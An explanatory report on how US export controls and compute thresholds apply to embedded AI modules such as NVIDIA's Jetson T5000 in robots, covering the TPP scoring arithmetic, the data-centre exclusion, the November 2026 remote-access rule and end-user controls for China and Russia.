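# Compute thresholds and export controls for AI hardware built into robots

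## What are embedded AI modules, and what do compute rules measure?

An embedded AI module is a small, low-power computer, with an AI processor and memory, that a manufacturer builds into a robot, drone, vehicle or camera so that the machine can run AI models locally. Regulators wrote their compute rules mainly for data-centre accelerators, the high-power chips that companies network by the thousand to train and serve large models, and for the very large training runs that these chips make possible. The United States restricts exports of chips above certain levels of performance, and some laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. A robot can contain an AI chip and run a trained model, so whether either kind of rule applies to it depends on exactly what the rule measures. This is easy to get wrong because the quantities have similar units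 and advertised figures are rarely the ones that a rule uses.

### Inside a module

The Jetson T5000 is the top module in the robotics range of NVIDIA, the American chip designer. When NVIDIA put it on general sale in August 2025, it named Agility Robotics, Amazon Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure among the early adopters, and priced the developer kit, a module with a board to plug it into, from $3,499 (NVIDIA, 2025). The module's headline performance was 2,070 teraflops, where a teraflop means a trillion arithmetic operations a second. This figure needs more explanation, which is given below.

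The module is about the size of a thick slice of bread. In the full data sheet for the series, NVIDIA (2026) lists its dimensions as 100 by 87 by 15 millimetres and its weight as about 350 grams. A graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy arithmetic for neural networks, and a 14-core Arm processor runs the operating system and ordinary control software. The two share 128 gigabytes of memory, which they can read at 273 gigabytes a second. Other circuits decode video and calculate depth from pairs of camera images. The module connects directly to up to six cameras and to CAN, the wiring standard that links controllers in vehicles and industrial machines. Storage is external. The robot maker plugs the module into a carrier board through a single 699-pin connector and can set its power draw, which is 40 to 130 watts according to a shorter NVIDIA data sheet.

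Putting all this on one board saves space. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Brings Greater Intelligence to Robotics with Jetson Thor* (2025) describes the design as an attempt to reduce contention between perception, planning and motor control, which have traditionally run as separate workloads that delay one another. For instance, a developer can split the GPU into two isolated parts and reserve one for critical work.

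The T5000 is unusually powerful for an embedded module. NVIDIA also sells the less powerful Jetson Orin Nano, with 8 gigabytes of memory and 67 trillion operations a second, and AGX Orin, with 64 gigabytes and 275 trillion. Both speeds are in a different number format from the T5000's headline figure, so they are not directly comparable with it. A performance-based rule that does not cover the T5000 will not cover these modules either.

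The H100, a data-centre accelerator that still serves as a common yardstick, is designed to work in groups, while the T5000 is designed to work alone inside a machine. The H100 version for large servers has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than the T5000, but NVIDIA gives its reading speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, twelve times the module's. It draws up to 700 watts, not counting the server's processor. Servers hold four or eight H100s, each with links of 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours. The T5000's four Ethernet connections, at 25 gigabits a second each, are together dozens of times slower.

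### Why robots compute on board

Many newer robots run a robot foundation model, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The usual kind in research is the vision-language-action model, which is built on a model that already handles images and text. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models run in a loop. The model takes in the latest camera images and produces a batch of 10 to 50 future actions. The robot carries them out, and the model runs again on new images. One widely used model, π0, runs about twice a second and needs at most a tenth of a second each time. These models are much smaller than chatbot models, typically with 1 to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and they need around 10 gigabytes of memory.

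A robot has to wait if its model is slow to produce the next actions. *vla.cpp* (2026), a paper on software for running such models, reports a test in which an industrial arm picked up a cup and dropped it into a basket. The arm performed 25 actions at 20 a second, which takes 1.25 seconds, and then stood still until the next batch arrived. Each batch therefore took roughly 1.25 seconds plus the wait. The arm's overall rate was 17.7 actions a second with a wait of 0.11 seconds, and 5.0 with a wait of 3.65 seconds.

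Putting the computer on the robot avoids network delay, but a large chip some distance away can still finish sooner than a small one on board. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the delays for π0. A Jetson Thor on the robot needs about 53 milliseconds. A B100, a newer data-centre accelerator than the H100, needs about 28 milliseconds over a 5G connection to a nearby server, network included. Over 4G the same chip takes 73 milliseconds, longer than the Thor, and over 4G to a distant cloud it takes 273. These are theoretical best cases from a model of the hardware. In a check against the model, a real system on a desktop card reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed. Adamopoulos and colleagues also measured an advantage for remote computing, with delays up to about three times lower on a server over Wi-Fi 7 than on a Jetson Thor on the robot.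 However, they ran the Thor at 70 watts, well below its default of 120, which makes the server look somewhat better by comparison.

When the network is good, a remote server can have the shorter delay, so the case for the module rests more on places where the network is bad or absent. Jiang and colleagues assumed a fixed delay and capacity for each network, an assumption that fails for a drone beyond radio range. *EagleVLA* (2026), a paper on faster control from on-board computers, notes that relying on a remote server limits the area in which a robot can move. A module avoids this limit because it needs no connection. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a compact model entirely offline on hardware of the older Jetson Orin class, at about 150 milliseconds per cycle.

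Robots use a module as their on-board computer, rather than a bigger chip, to save power. According to *EagleVLA*, a desktop RTX 4090 card cuts a robot's battery life to a sixth of what a Jetson Orin allows. Modules also drain the battery. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which on-board inference shortened a robot's working time by up to 45 percent.

Whether a robot needs an embedded module therefore depends on the type of machine. A factory with fixed arms and good Wi-Fi may well run them from a server, which needs the kind of chip that export rules were written to control. Drones, vehicles and humanoids that leave the building need a module. Jiang and colleagues calculated that splitting one model between server and module was always slower than using the server alone, and usually slower than using the module alone, because the robot first has to download a large set of intermediate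 results. The robot's software as a whole is easier to divide. NVIDIA distinguishes motor control, where delay is critical, from high-level reasoning, which can take longer, so a robot could run motor control on board and reasoning on a server.

### Training, inference and the two units

Training a model means repeatedly running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters. Inference means using the trained model. In robotics, the two usually happen in different places. In NVIDIA's typical workflow for its Jetson modules, the developer starts with a trained model, exports it, optimises it for the chip and installs it on the device.

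The same chip can be used for both training and inference. NVIDIA builds the H100 for both, and the T5000 is not strictly an inference device. Its GPU supports an 8-bit number format that, according to the data sheet, NVIDIA expects developers to use for gradients, the adjustments a model receives in training. Someone could fine-tune a small model on a robot, but training a large one there would not be feasible, partly because of the module's modest memory speed and slow links to other modules.

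Two units follow from this, and they differ by a single letter and a slash. FLOP, in this usage, counts arithmetic operations in total, as kilometres count distance. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them, as kilometres an hour give speed. A chip has a rate. A training run has a total. Jiang and colleagues use both in the formula at the centre of their model, which gives the time that each step of a calculation takes:

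$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOP needed}}{\text{FLOP/s of the chip}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to read or write}}{\text{memory speed}}\right)$$

The second term matters a great deal for modules. The language part of π0 has about 2 billion parameters, or 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Reading those once takes a T5000 about 15 milliseconds, however fast its arithmetic, and an H100 a little over one. Jiang and colleagues concluded that every part of π0 is limited by memory on the Thor, while on the other chips they examined only the last part is. This is why they put the H100 at more than eight times the Thor's speed on this model, although its peak arithmetic at equal precision is only about four times as fast. (They credit the Thor with rather more 16-bit arithmetic than NVIDIA's published figures support. Correcting that would, if anything, widen the gap.)

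Performance also varies with software. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed 18 open robot models in 19 configurations on a Jetson AGX Thor, the developer kit that contains the T5000. Without optional optimisations, the time to generate actions ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of the 19 configurations produced actions as fast as the robot benchmark LIBERO executes them. All 19 ran on the same hardware, so peak FLOP/s was the same. A rule based on peak FLOP/s measures the hardware's maximum computing rate, and a robot may achieve much less in use.

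### Number formats and sparsity

The peak depends on how precisely the chip calculates. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser, but they take up less memory and the chip can process more of them at once. The four-bit format FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the scale and one for the remaining detail, so it can express at most sixteen values. Chips recover some range by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. Trained models often work surprisingly well at low precision. Williams and colleagues fine-tuned their robot model at 32 bits and then compressed it to 4 bits for the device.

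As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits used to store each number doubles the rate of computation. The T5000 peaks at 517 teraflops with 8-bit numbers and 1,035 with 4-bit numbers, both without sparsity.

Sparsity is the other source of large figures. Some of a model's parameters contribute little, and a developer can set them to zero in a regular pattern. Recent NVIDIA chips can then skip the zeros, which raises the peak rate by up to a factor of two. A sparse figure assumes this speedup, while a dense figure assumes that the chip has to process every number. For a model without the required pattern of zeros, the dense figure is the maximum rate.

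Manufacturers tend to advertise the sparse figure and don't always say so. The T5000's 2,070 teraflops is a sparse figure, which NVIDIA discloses in the data sheets but did not mention in the 2025 press release. It is also for 4-bit numbers at the module's highest power setting; at the default 120 watts, the figure is 1,820. For the H100, NVIDIA marks the sparse figures with an asterisk and explains in a footnote that they are half as high without sparsity.

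| | Jetson T5000 | H100 (large-server version) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 4-bit, sparse | 2,070 teraflops | not listed |
| Peak rate, 8-bit, sparse | 1,035 teraflops | 3,958 teraflops |
| Peak rate, 8-bit, dense | 517 teraflops | 1,979 teraflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 273 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 130 W (whole module) | 700 W (accelerator only) |

The T5000, a module built into robots, has about a quarter of the computing power of the H100, a data-centre accelerator, when both are measured in the same number format and with the same assumption about sparsity. The T5000's headline figure of 2,070 is higher than the H100's dense 8-bit figure of 1,979 only because the two figures differ in format and sparsity assumption. A quarter of an H100 is still a lot for a 350-gram board that can run on a battery, which is why the question of export controls comes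 up.

### The three quantities in the rules

Rules on AI computing use three different quantities. To see how they differ, suppose that one chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 1,000 teraflops.

That rate is the **performance of one chip**. Export controls use it because it describes a physical object that can be shipped.

Suppose a company networks 1,000 of these chips to work on one problem. Their **combined rate** is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. This rate describes an installation, and a rule based on it would place duties on whoever owns or operates the cluster. If the chips were in a thousand separate warehouses with no network between them, their rates would add up to the same total, but they could not practically train a large model together.

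If the company runs the cluster at full speed for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, it performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, so the true total would be lower. The total FLOP used to train a model is its **training compute**, and laws with training-compute thresholds use it to determine which developers have duties. It doesn't depend on how long training takes, so a single chip running for about 32 years would reach the same total. A copy of the model on a robot has the same training compute as a copy in a data centre, and running inference on the robot doesn't add to it.

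The US export controls on AI chips are based on the performance of a single chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on commercial goods with military uses, introduced them in October 2022 to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the test for chips to make the controls more effective and the calculation simpler for exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) focused its explanation of the revision on the training of advanced models on advanced chips, but it was also concerned that China wanted to use the chips to deploy such models.

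An **Export Control Classification Number (ECCN)** is a code that determines which US export rules apply to an item. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. The controls also cover computers that contain these chips, so soldering a chip onto a module does not by itself exempt it.

The rules score a chip by its **total processing performance (TPP)**, which is its peak dense rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. If it performs 500 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is still 8,000. Chips process shorter numbers faster, but multiplying by the bit length offsets this, so a manufacturer cannot change the score much by quoting a different format. An exporter who mistakenly used the advertised sparse rate for this chip would get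 16,000.

**Performance density** is the TPP divided by the applicable chip area in square millimetres. If the chip in the example measures 800 square millimetres, its performance density is 10. A chip half as large and half as fast would have a TPP of 4,000 but the same density, so a designer cannot lower performance density just by splitting a large chip into smaller ones.

Neither score accounts for power, the machine the chip ends up in, or memory speed, which is often the real bottleneck for robot models. The combined rate of a cluster applies to machines linked by a fast network, and a robot usually has Wi-Fi at best. Training compute is a property of the model, and in most cases the developer completed the training in a data centre before the robot was switched on.

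## Are robot modules powerful enough to fall under US chip controls?

NVIDIA's top robotics module, the Jetson T5000, has enough computing power to fall under the US chip controls. It is excluded because NVIDIA does not design or market it for data centres and because its total processing performance (TPP) is about 4,140, below the 4,800 at which the exclusion ends. A successor with a TPP 16 percent higher would come under the controls.

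### The limits and the data-centre exclusion

*The Commerce Control List* sets the limits for chips in entry 3A090. The limits below are from the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations, as of 12 August 2026.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
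| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the surrounding rules considerably in November 2026 but left these numbers the same. A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one of the four rows. The type of chip doesn't matter, since the entry expressly includes GPUs as well as neural and vision processors, the kinds used in robots and cameras.

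Note 2 to the entry exempts robot modules because it excludes "items that are not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and that also "do not have a 'total processing performance' of 4800 or more". A gaming chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,000 is too powerful to qualify for the exemption, and a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 does not qualify because of its intended use.

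The "designed or marketed" test depends partly on advertising. On a plain reading, NVIDIA could bring the T5000 under the controls by promoting it for servers, without changing the hardware. How a buyer uses the module doesn't affect its classification. If a factory put fifty T5000s in a rack and ran its robot arms from them, each would still be an item that NVIDIA had designed and marketed for machines.

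A robot maker buys a board rather than a bare chip. The entry for computers, 4A090, sets no performance limits of its own. It covers computers, electronic assemblies and components with a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a or .b. Nine other entries have a paragraph ending in .z that does the same for particular electronics, computers and encryption products. The bureau added those paragraphs in October 2023 to replace a vaguer reference to any other item that met the chip limits, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under Note 4 to 3A090, a chip that Note 2 excludes does not count under 4A090 or the .z paragraphs either, so the exclusion also covers the module that contains the chip and any computer that contains the module.

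### Scoring the T5000

The regulation defines TPP slightly more elaborately than "rate times bits":

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is nearly all the computation a neural network requires. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations. The 2 in the formula matches that convention, so an exporter using a data sheet's figure has already included it.

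For the T5000 the calculation runs:

1. Take the highest rate that the manufacturer claims. This is the advertised 2,070 teraflops with 4-bit numbers. Turning the power down on a particular robot doesn't lower the score, because the regulation uses the theoretical maximum.
2. Remove sparsity, which leaves 1,035 teraflops.
3. Multiply by the bit length. 1,035 × 4 = 4,140.
4. Repeat for the other number formats and keep the highest result. At 8 bits the T5000 manages 517 teraflops, and 517 × 8 = 4,136, practically the same.

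The result is 86 percent of 4,800. TPP is a sum over all the processing units on the chip, but this figure leaves out the small contribution from the T5000's 14 Arm cores and its vision and video circuits. These would have to add 660 points to change the outcome, equivalent to more than 80 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. General-purpose cores are much slower than that.

The regulation gives 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, as examples of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800. The equivalent at 4 bits is 1,200 trillion. An exporter who used the T5000's sparse rate would get a TPP of 8,280 and wrongly conclude that the module exceeds the threshold. Doubling the dense rate because of the 2 in the formula leads to the same error.

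The next criterion is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. If NVIDIA sold the T5000 for data centres, it would fall under 3A090.a or .b at any realistic chip area. Dividing its TPP of 4,140 by the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a.2 gives 699, so the T5000 would meet that threshold with a chip of up to 699 square millimetres. That is a very large chip; the H100's measures 814. If the T5000's chip were larger than 699, it would meet 3A090.b.2 instead, up to an area of 1,293 square millimetres, which is more than current lithography machines can print as a single chip.

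The same arithmetic gives the scores of other hardware. It uses NVIDIA's advertised ratings, halved where they assume sparsity.

| Hardware | Rating used | TPP | Share of 4,800 | Within 3A090 limits without the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 67 trillion, 8-bit, sparse | about 270 | 6% | No |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 trillion, 8-bit, sparse | 1,100 | 23% | No |
| Jetson T4000 | 1,200 trillion, 4-bit, sparse | 2,400 | 50% | Yes, on density |
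| DRIVE AGX Thor (vehicles) | 2,000 trillion, 4-bit, sparse | about 4,000 | 83% | Yes, on density |
| Jetson T5000 | 2,070 trillion, 4-bit, sparse | 4,140 | 86% | Yes, on density |
| H20 (data centre) | 296 trillion, 8-bit, dense | about 2,370 | 49% | No, narrowly |
| H100 (data centre) | 1,979 trillion, 8-bit, dense | 15,832 | 330% | Yes, on TPP alone |

NVIDIA's older Orin modules don't need the exclusion, because their TPP is below 1,600, the lowest in the entry, but its best robot modules, the Thor generation, do.

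The entry is stricter for data-centre chips than for other chips. When NVIDIA made the H20, a data-centre chip for China, after the 2023 rules, it kept the TPP just under 2,400 and the density, at about 2.9, just under 3.2, because a data-centre chip has to stay below the thresholds in all four rows. The T5000 is outside the entry even though its TPP is 75 percent higher. The H20 reads its memory about fifteen times as fast, however, so the T5000's higher TPP doesn't make it the better chip for running large models.

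The row for DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for vehicles, is based on the assumption that its advertised rate is sparse, as it is for the closely related T5000. If the rate were dense, the TPP would be 8,000. Sellers' published classifications point to the lower TPP. They list the DRIVE AGX Thor kit under 4A994.L, an entry for lower-performance computers, and earlier Jetson modules under 5A992.c, an entry for mass-market products with encryption. A product in the encryption entry that contained a 3A090 chip would have the code 5A992.z. These are the companies' own classifications and do not bind the Bureau of Industry and Security. A module listed under these entries may also still need a licence, because other rules depend on the recipient and the use.

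### Two modules in one robot

Some robots need more computing power than one module supplies, so their makers install two. Two T5000s have a combined TPP of 8,280, but for classification each counts separately, at 4,140. This is because the regulation defines TPP as the total over the processing units "on the integrated circuit", and each module has its own integrated circuit.

This means the threshold applies to each chip package. Suppose NVIDIA built a module with two pieces of silicon, each equal to the T5000's, in one package. The eCFR text uses the plural "logic dies" when it defines a circuit's chip area, so the package would most naturally count as one integrated circuit with a TPP of 8,280, which would make it a controlled item. The same silicon on two separate boards, connected by a cable inside the robot, would not be controlled. The two-board robot would be somewhat slower when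 running one model across both chips, but the difference might be negligible if it ran vision on one chip and motor control on the other.

Other parts of the rules do add chips together, which is probably where the confusion starts. CustomsMobile, an unofficial online copy of the regulations, reproduces an instruction for licence applicants to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in each exported item. The bureau receives this total only when a licence is already necessary, and it doesn't determine whether one is needed. The November 2026 rule also adds chips together, but only controlled chips in data centres.

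### A module that passes 4,800

NVIDIA's next robotics module will probably reach the threshold, a TPP of 4,800, unless the company deliberately stays below it. That TPP corresponds to 2,400 teraflops at 4 bits with sparsity, the format NVIDIA advertises. The T5000 already has 2,070, so the next module needs to be only 1.16 times as fast to reach the threshold. The T5000 was nearly four times as fast as its predecessor, AGX Orin, with both measured in the same format.

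Passing the threshold would make the chip a 3A090.a item and the module a 4A090 item or one of the .z items, but this would not amount to a ban. The entry allows two licence exceptions for 3A090.a chips that have a TPP of at least 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), on the legal site Mondaq, explains that the difference between the exceptions depends on the US system of country groups.

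**Notified Advanced Computing (NAC)** covers exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, as well as exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of these places. The exporter notifies the bureau through its online system, and after 25 days the bureau says whether the exporter may use the exception.

The **Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)** exception covers exports to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States lists over national-security and missile-technology concerns. It requires no notice. Both exceptions require a written purchase order.

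A Chinese robot maker could therefore still receive a faster module, as long as the bureau did not object. The main change would be that the bureau got advance notice of shipments of the best robot modules to China. It gets no such notice for the T5000, because that module falls outside 3A090. The bureau abolished two other exceptions when it overhauled the advanced-chip rules in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not list NAC or ACA among those removed.

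A manufacturer may still prefer to avoid the procedure, and NVIDIA has done so before. Its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, which put it over the 4,800 limit when the October 2023 rules came in, even though it was not a data-centre product. Within months NVIDIA launched the RTX 4090D for China, with about a tenth of the processing cores disabled and a TPP of about 4,700. NVIDIA evidently considered the 25-day notice burdensome or its outcome uncertain, since it chose to sell a slower card instead. Robot makers have even more reason than gamers to want a dependable supply, because they design a machine around one module and buy that module for years.

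A "T5000D" held just under 4,800 TPP could still be a much better robot computer. Memory speed limits how fast the robot model π0 runs on the Thor, and TPP doesn't count memory speed. NVIDIA could double it, leave arithmetic performance unchanged, and sell a module with the same TPP that runs models like π0 up to twice as fast. The threshold would slow growth in advertised computing performance more than growth in what robots can do.

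It is harder to say how the rules would treat a complete robot with a controlled chip inside. None of the nine .z paragraphs belongs to an entry for robots as machines. But *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US rules remains so after it is built into a foreign-made board, server or other item. A module shipped to a robot factory would plainly be a controlled item. To export the finished robot, a company would need a classification for the machine as well as the chip, ideally from the bureau in writing.

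### Tests based on memory speed

Officials have begun to use memory speed as a measure alongside TPP. Embedded modules come nowhere near the levels they have chosen.

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, although the chip was below the limits of 3A090. NVIDIA disclosed that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth, or a combination of both. The government imposed the requirement by letter, without adding a numerical limit to the public list. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, while the T5000's is 273, or 7 percent of that. The T5000's network links fall even further short of the H20's.

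In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on licence applications for end users in China and Macau. Certain commercially available products now get case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Being under these limits makes a licence easier to obtain, but exceeding them does not create a duty to apply for one. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates a TPP of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H200 and 20,919 for AMD's MI325X, which puts both data-centre chips under the TPP limit. The T5000 does not need the relaxed policy because it requires no licence on performance alone. A successor with a TPP just over 4,800 would be far below both limits, so its exporter could seek a licence under case-by-case review if the bureau turned down a NAC notice.

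A third test, in paragraph 3A090.c, applies to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor in data-centre accelerators. The test covers this memory if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package or stack. The T5000's memory would exceed this limit only if all of it fit into less than 137 square millimetres, about the area of a fingernail. The module uses ordinary low-power memory, which takes up several times as much room. The paragraph also excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

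Memory speed therefore separates the T5000 from data-centre chips much more clearly than TPP does. If the bureau replaced TPP with a memory-speed test set near the levels of 2025 or 2026, several more generations of robot modules could stay below its threshold.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest large revision, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. (The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which an executive order has made the official term for AI.) It is not about robots, but some of its provisions affect embedded hardware, or will once modules pass 4,800.

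**Remote access to data centres.** An exporter now needs a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies from Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million points of TPP. The total can come from one site or from several that share their work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "aggregate TPP" as the combined TPP of the advanced chips and listed equipment at the site or sites. T5000s are neither, so under that wording they add nothing to the total, although nearly 2,900 of them would together have 12 million points.

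The control does affect Chinese robot companies that train their models on rented chips in Malaysia or run their factory arms from a server there, because they depend on the service that the bureau wants to restrict. The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, according to the National Law Review. A company that needs fewer than that stays below the limit by itself, but the bureau adds together the access that a data centre gives to all such companies. The exemption for systems that only recommend products or content doesn't cover robots. An on-board module doesn't depend on a data centre abroad, so the rule slightly strengthens the case for putting the computer in the robot.

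**Diversion-risk countries.** Exporters now also need a licence to send controlled chips, and computers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a heightened risk that someone will pass them on to prohibited users. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies whatever the items are used for. It does not affect today's modules, which are not controlled, but for a module with a TPP above 4,800 it could matter more than the rules for China. An electronics factory in Thailand that built such modules into warehouse robots would need a licence for its supplies unless it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the supplier would have to send the bureau monthly reports with each product's TPP and the quantity shipped. The National Law Review says most licence exceptions are unavailable for these five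 countries, so the manufacturer could not assume that the easier treatment for chips outside data centres would apply.

Beyond these five, the licence requirement again covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had extended it worldwide in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The August text of 3A090 still contained the worldwide requirement, so its performance limits are correct but its country coverage is out of date.

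The foundry presumption can affect even an embedded chip of modest performance today. When a chip factory or packaging company exports a logic chip made with an advanced process, roughly 16 nanometres or below, the bureau presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centres unless the factory shows otherwise. If the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, its data sheet or a similar statement is enough. For other designers, it was enough for the factory or an approved packaging company to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That route suited small chips for cameras, drones and robots.

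In November the bureau stopped factories from using the transistor count to show that chips from many designers are not data-centre chips. The restriction applies if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five diversion-risk countries. According to the National Law Review, such a designer now generally has to be approved or authorized, and without that status a chip that falls under 3A090.a needs a licence whatever its destination. If a company in Shenzhen designed a robot chip with a tenth of the T5000's performance and had it made in Taiwan, the chip would have a TPP of about 400, a quarter of the lowest limit in 3A090. The factory would still have to treat it as a data-centre chip, whatever its transistor count.

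The effect extends beyond China. Holland & Knight notes that designers of advanced chips headquartered in Israel cannot become "authorized" and expects immediate disruption for any that the bureau has not already approved. A chip's purpose and performance thus protect an American designer of robot hardware, while a foreign designer may need the bureau's approval to have a much weaker product manufactured.

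### The Wassenaar and EU lists

Other countries' controls add little to the US restrictions on embedded modules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export lists for arms and dual-use goods, has not adopted the American TPP limits because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Its main performance test for computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Robot modules score very low on this test because they do nearly all of their AI work at 4 to 16 bits. The European Union bases its own dual-use list largely on Wassenaar's, but in 2025 it added some technologies on which the Wassenaar members could not agree, including advanced computing chips. A European exporter therefore has to check the EU text as well as the American classification. A module that contains American technology can need a licence under both systems.

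## Which rules apply to modules below the performance line, and do they work?

Below the performance limits, US export rules depend mainly on who receives a module and what they will use it for. A seller can ship an NVIDIA Jetson module to an ordinary Chinese robot maker without a licence, but needs one to ship it to a company on the US trade blacklist and is unlikely to get one for a Russian buyer. Most of these end-user controls apply regardless of the chip's speed. Some modules clearly still reach Russia. Since 2025 Ukrainian investigators have linked Jetson modules to four families of Russian weapon, and at least one of the modules is a model that NVIDIA released only after the company had left Russia. How much the controls do stop is much harder to establish.

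### What a low classification still requires

Sellers list earlier Jetson modules under the mass-market code 5A992.c and NVIDIA's Thor vehicle computer under 4A994.L, both near the bottom of the Commerce Control List. The only lower category is EAR99, the eCFR designation for goods that are subject to the export rules but not on the list.

The codes carry only anti-terrorism controls, which require a licence for the few countries that the US government regards as sponsors of terrorism. These controls largely overlap with embargoes. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 746*, a copy of the embargo rules, includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the occupied parts of Ukraine. China is not among them, so neither code by itself requires a seller to get a licence for China.

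Russia and Belarus are on that list too, and for them the rule is close to a complete ban. eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* requires a licence to send either country anything with a code on the Commerce Control List, however low the code. The exceptions are narrow, and a 2024 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* still lets mass-market encryption products go without a licence to certain civilian recipients, such as the wholly owned subsidiary of an American company. The bureau's published answers on the rule explain that an independent contractor in Russia who works directly for an American company doesn't qualify for the usual encryption exception. Making a module in Asia doesn't necessarily avoid the licence requirement. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations*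 (2022) added two "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

The **Entity List** is a blacklist of named companies and organisations. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, an American supplier cannot ship goods, software or technology to any of them without a licence, which the government will probably refuse. An entry usually covers everything subject to the export rules, so a $249 Jetson needs a licence just as an H100 does. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension that November for a year. A seller now has to check whether the extension is back in force and, if so, who owns the buyer.

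The bureau also restricts sales to foreign armed forces and their suppliers, including ones that it has never put on a list. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a seller needs a licence to send certain items to China if it has "knowledge" that they are meant, even in part, for a military end use or a military end user. The bureau starts from a presumption that it will refuse. All three terms are broad:

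- A **military end use** includes building the item into a weapon, but also using it to help develop, produce, operate or repair one.
- A **military end user** can be the army, the national police or an intelligence agency, or any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses.
- **Knowledge** includes being aware of a high probability. A seller who deliberately avoids finding out has it too.

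The bureau's list of military end users is incomplete, so sellers have to judge for themselves whether unlisted companies in China qualify. Outside China, the control covers only the Chinese military end users on the list. Until 2020 it covered exports for military uses in China, but not other exports to military users there. The bureau added military users in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), and told exporters to take particular care because China's civilian and military industries are so closely integrated.

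The military rule for Russia and Belarus now covers any item. The original 2022 version left out products under 5A992.c, the code sellers use for Jetsons, unless the buyer was a government body or a state-owned enterprise.

For China, the rule covers only items on a separate list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a copy from August 2026, includes all of entry 5A992, but includes computers under 4A994 only if their adjusted peak performance is above 0.5 trillion weighted operations a second. Robot modules score very low on this measure, so one under 4A994.L is probably below the limit. On a plain reading, a seller who knows that the customer is a Chinese weapons maker needs a licence to supply an earlier Jetson, but may not need one for the far more powerful Thor vehicle computer.

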